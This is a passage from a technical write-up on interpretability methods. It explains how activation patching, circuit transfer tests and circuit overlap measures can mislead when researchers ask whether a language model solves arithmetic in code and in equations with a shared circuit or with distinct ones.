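Patching at the wrong layer can hide a shared circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task. A prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" repeats a sequence of words, and the model has to continue the second copy with "D". They paired prompts with different answers and copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, the donor, into the last position of the other. In the first three layers, the patch never made the model give the donor's answer. At the best layer, it did so in 92% to 98% of cases in the four larger models. Both prompts in a pair required the same copying procedure, so the failures at the early layers do not show whether the runs share a circuit.

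The wrong patch size, misaligned positions or activations outside their usual range can also hide a shared circuit, as in the experiments on prompt templates and images. Later layers can undo part of a change. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled, when they take over some of its work. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 logits to the correct answer would lower the answer's logit by only 0.9, so a removal experiment can make a shared head look unimportant. A negative mover head, like the one Merullo and colleagues manipulated, can also lower the logit of a correct answer that a patch has made more likely, so that the rescue narrowly fails.

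Researchers can check for several of these problems by first patching between two prompts in the failing format. For example, they could copy activations from the equation 20+41 into 28+47, at the same site and with the same number of components as in the cross-format patch. If the output does not move towards 61, the patch is unsuitable for detecting a shared circuit, so its failure across formats is uninformative. If the output does move towards 61, the site and size are probably adequate. Distinct circuits then become more likely, but the positions or the encoding of the operands may still differ between formats.

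### AND, OR and the direction of the patch

A rescue can also fail because a step needs several components at once. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two simple ways components A and B can feed a third component, which needs correct input from both in an AND gate but from only one in an OR gate.

| Wiring | Copy A from the working run into the failing run | Copy A from the failing run into the working run |
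|---|---|---|
| AND | No rescue, because B is still wrong | The working run fails |
| OR | Rescue | No change, because B is still right |

This table assumes that both components are wrong in the failing run. In arithmetic, the two operand representations form an AND gate because the model needs both numbers to compute 28+47. If the equation run represents both badly, copying only "28" or only "47" from the code run will not correct the answer. A researcher who tried each one separately would find no rescue and might infer that the circuits are distinct. Copying both would correct the answer if the equation run can use them.

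Two heads could form an OR gate if each can bring "47" to the last token. If neither does so in the equation run, patching either head rescues that run. Corrupting one head in the working code run doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who patched only into that run would miss both.

The two directions therefore need separate experiments, and neither experiment shows that the failing format normally uses the same components as the working one. To show that, researchers have to disable the components on problems the model solves in the failing format.

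### Whether a circuit found on one prompt works on another

Researchers can also compare circuits without attempting a rescue. They find a circuit on one set of prompts, switch off everything outside it, and measure how much of the model's performance remains on another set.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: the names task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. They wrote several variants of each task, 32 in all, that changed the syntax, complexity or type of content without changing the task itself. Some variants used the passive instead of the active voice, and others replaced names with single letters.

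They used 600 prompts per variant to find a circuit and 200 to test it. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, as Naganna and colleagues did, but based the score on the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1. They counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did and sampling noise could not explain the gap.

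Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. On the box task, a circuit that Qwen used to recall the first object scored 0.93 on prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. So a change that leaves the task intact can make a circuit fail. But a loss that barely exceeds the noise counts as a failure just as this large one does, so the 93 pairs with at least one failure do not all show separate mechanisms. On the addition task, which Rai and colleagues tested only in Llama, circuits transferred in both directions for three of the five pairs and in one direction for the other two.

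A circuit that works for two formats may contain two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition and box problems. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box problems, while circuits found on one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. In the mixed circuit, 15% of the connections belonged only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. Pooling code and equations before looking for a circuit could therefore produce one that works on both without any shared computation. Naganna and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the neurons separately for each format.

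### What overlap shows

Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that they do different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. In the largest model, circuits found on words of different frequency shared 37% of their combined connections. When the researchers repeated the search on new prompts with words of the same frequency, the overlap was barely higher, at 39%. Much of the apparent difference therefore came from the search itself.

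The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found only in one frequency band's circuit to the connections that all the circuits shared. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Copying the residual stream between prompts from different bands worked as well as copying it within a band, to within half a percentage point.

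They also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task where the first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, removing heads or MLPs confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. This is a useful benchmark for formats because it shows what distinct circuits look like when the prompts differ by a single token. But code and equations differ in much more than word frequency, so the interchangeable circuits in the copying task do not show that arithmetic circuits are interchangeable.

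High overlap between circuits can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. Each example's circuit was the 10% of components with the highest scores, and each task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

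The combined circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits for two formats could easily overlap this much just because every task needs the same general-purpose components.

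Individual neurons gave the opposite result. A median of 3.9% of each example's neurons belonged to the combined circuit, and disabling a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's. Almost no neurons were common to two tasks, except between two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. This makes the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues found better evidence than shared heads or MLP blocks would be. But if the important neurons vary this much between problems, a list averaged over many problems may leave out much of what the model uses on any one of them.

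Both groups' removal experiments would be more informative if they included an unrelated task for comparison. If disabling the arithmetic neurons also stopped the model from recalling capital cities, their importance in all three arithmetic formats would be little evidence that they are specific to arithmetic. Li and Subramani found some arithmetic-specific components even among whole heads and MLP blocks. Disabling the components that were only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

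Overlap also depends on the search method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task, the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between circuits that one method found for different tasks. The overlap between text and images in one study therefore cannot be compared directly with the overlap between code and equations in another.

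Even within one format, a model may not use a single circuit. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. Sun ranked Gemma-2-2B's connections by importance for each group and linked groups whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced about five families, such as problems with operands of equal length and problems with a longer first operand. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups formed a single family. Swapping the lengths of the two operands sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

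How many addition circuits the model has depends partly on how similar two circuits must be for the researcher to count them as one. For format-specific failures, it is more useful to compare the differences between formats with the differences within a single format. If the circuits for code and equations differ no more than those for short and long additions in the same notation, there is little reason to attribute the failures to a separate circuit for equations.

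### Results that would favour each hypothesis

No single test is decisive, but these results together would make a strong case for one hypothesis or the other:

| Test | Shared circuit | Distinct circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one operand from a different problem in the working format, before answer onset | The output moves to the answer for the new pair of operands | No shift, although the same patch works between two problems in the failing format |
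| Disable the working format's components on problems that the model solves in both formats | Both formats lose accuracy, but an unrelated task does not | Only the working format loses accuracy |
| Test each format's circuit on the other format | Each works nearly as well as the format's own circuit | Neither works better than a circuit from an unrelated task |

If a shared circuit also explains the failures, correcting its activations in the failing run should restore the answer, and disabling the same components afterwards should undo the rescue.

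The results may also differ between early and late components. If only late components pass the tests for a shared circuit, the formats have separate early circuits and a common output stage, as in the 28+47 example. Researchers could then repeat the removal experiment layer by layer to find where the early circuits merge.
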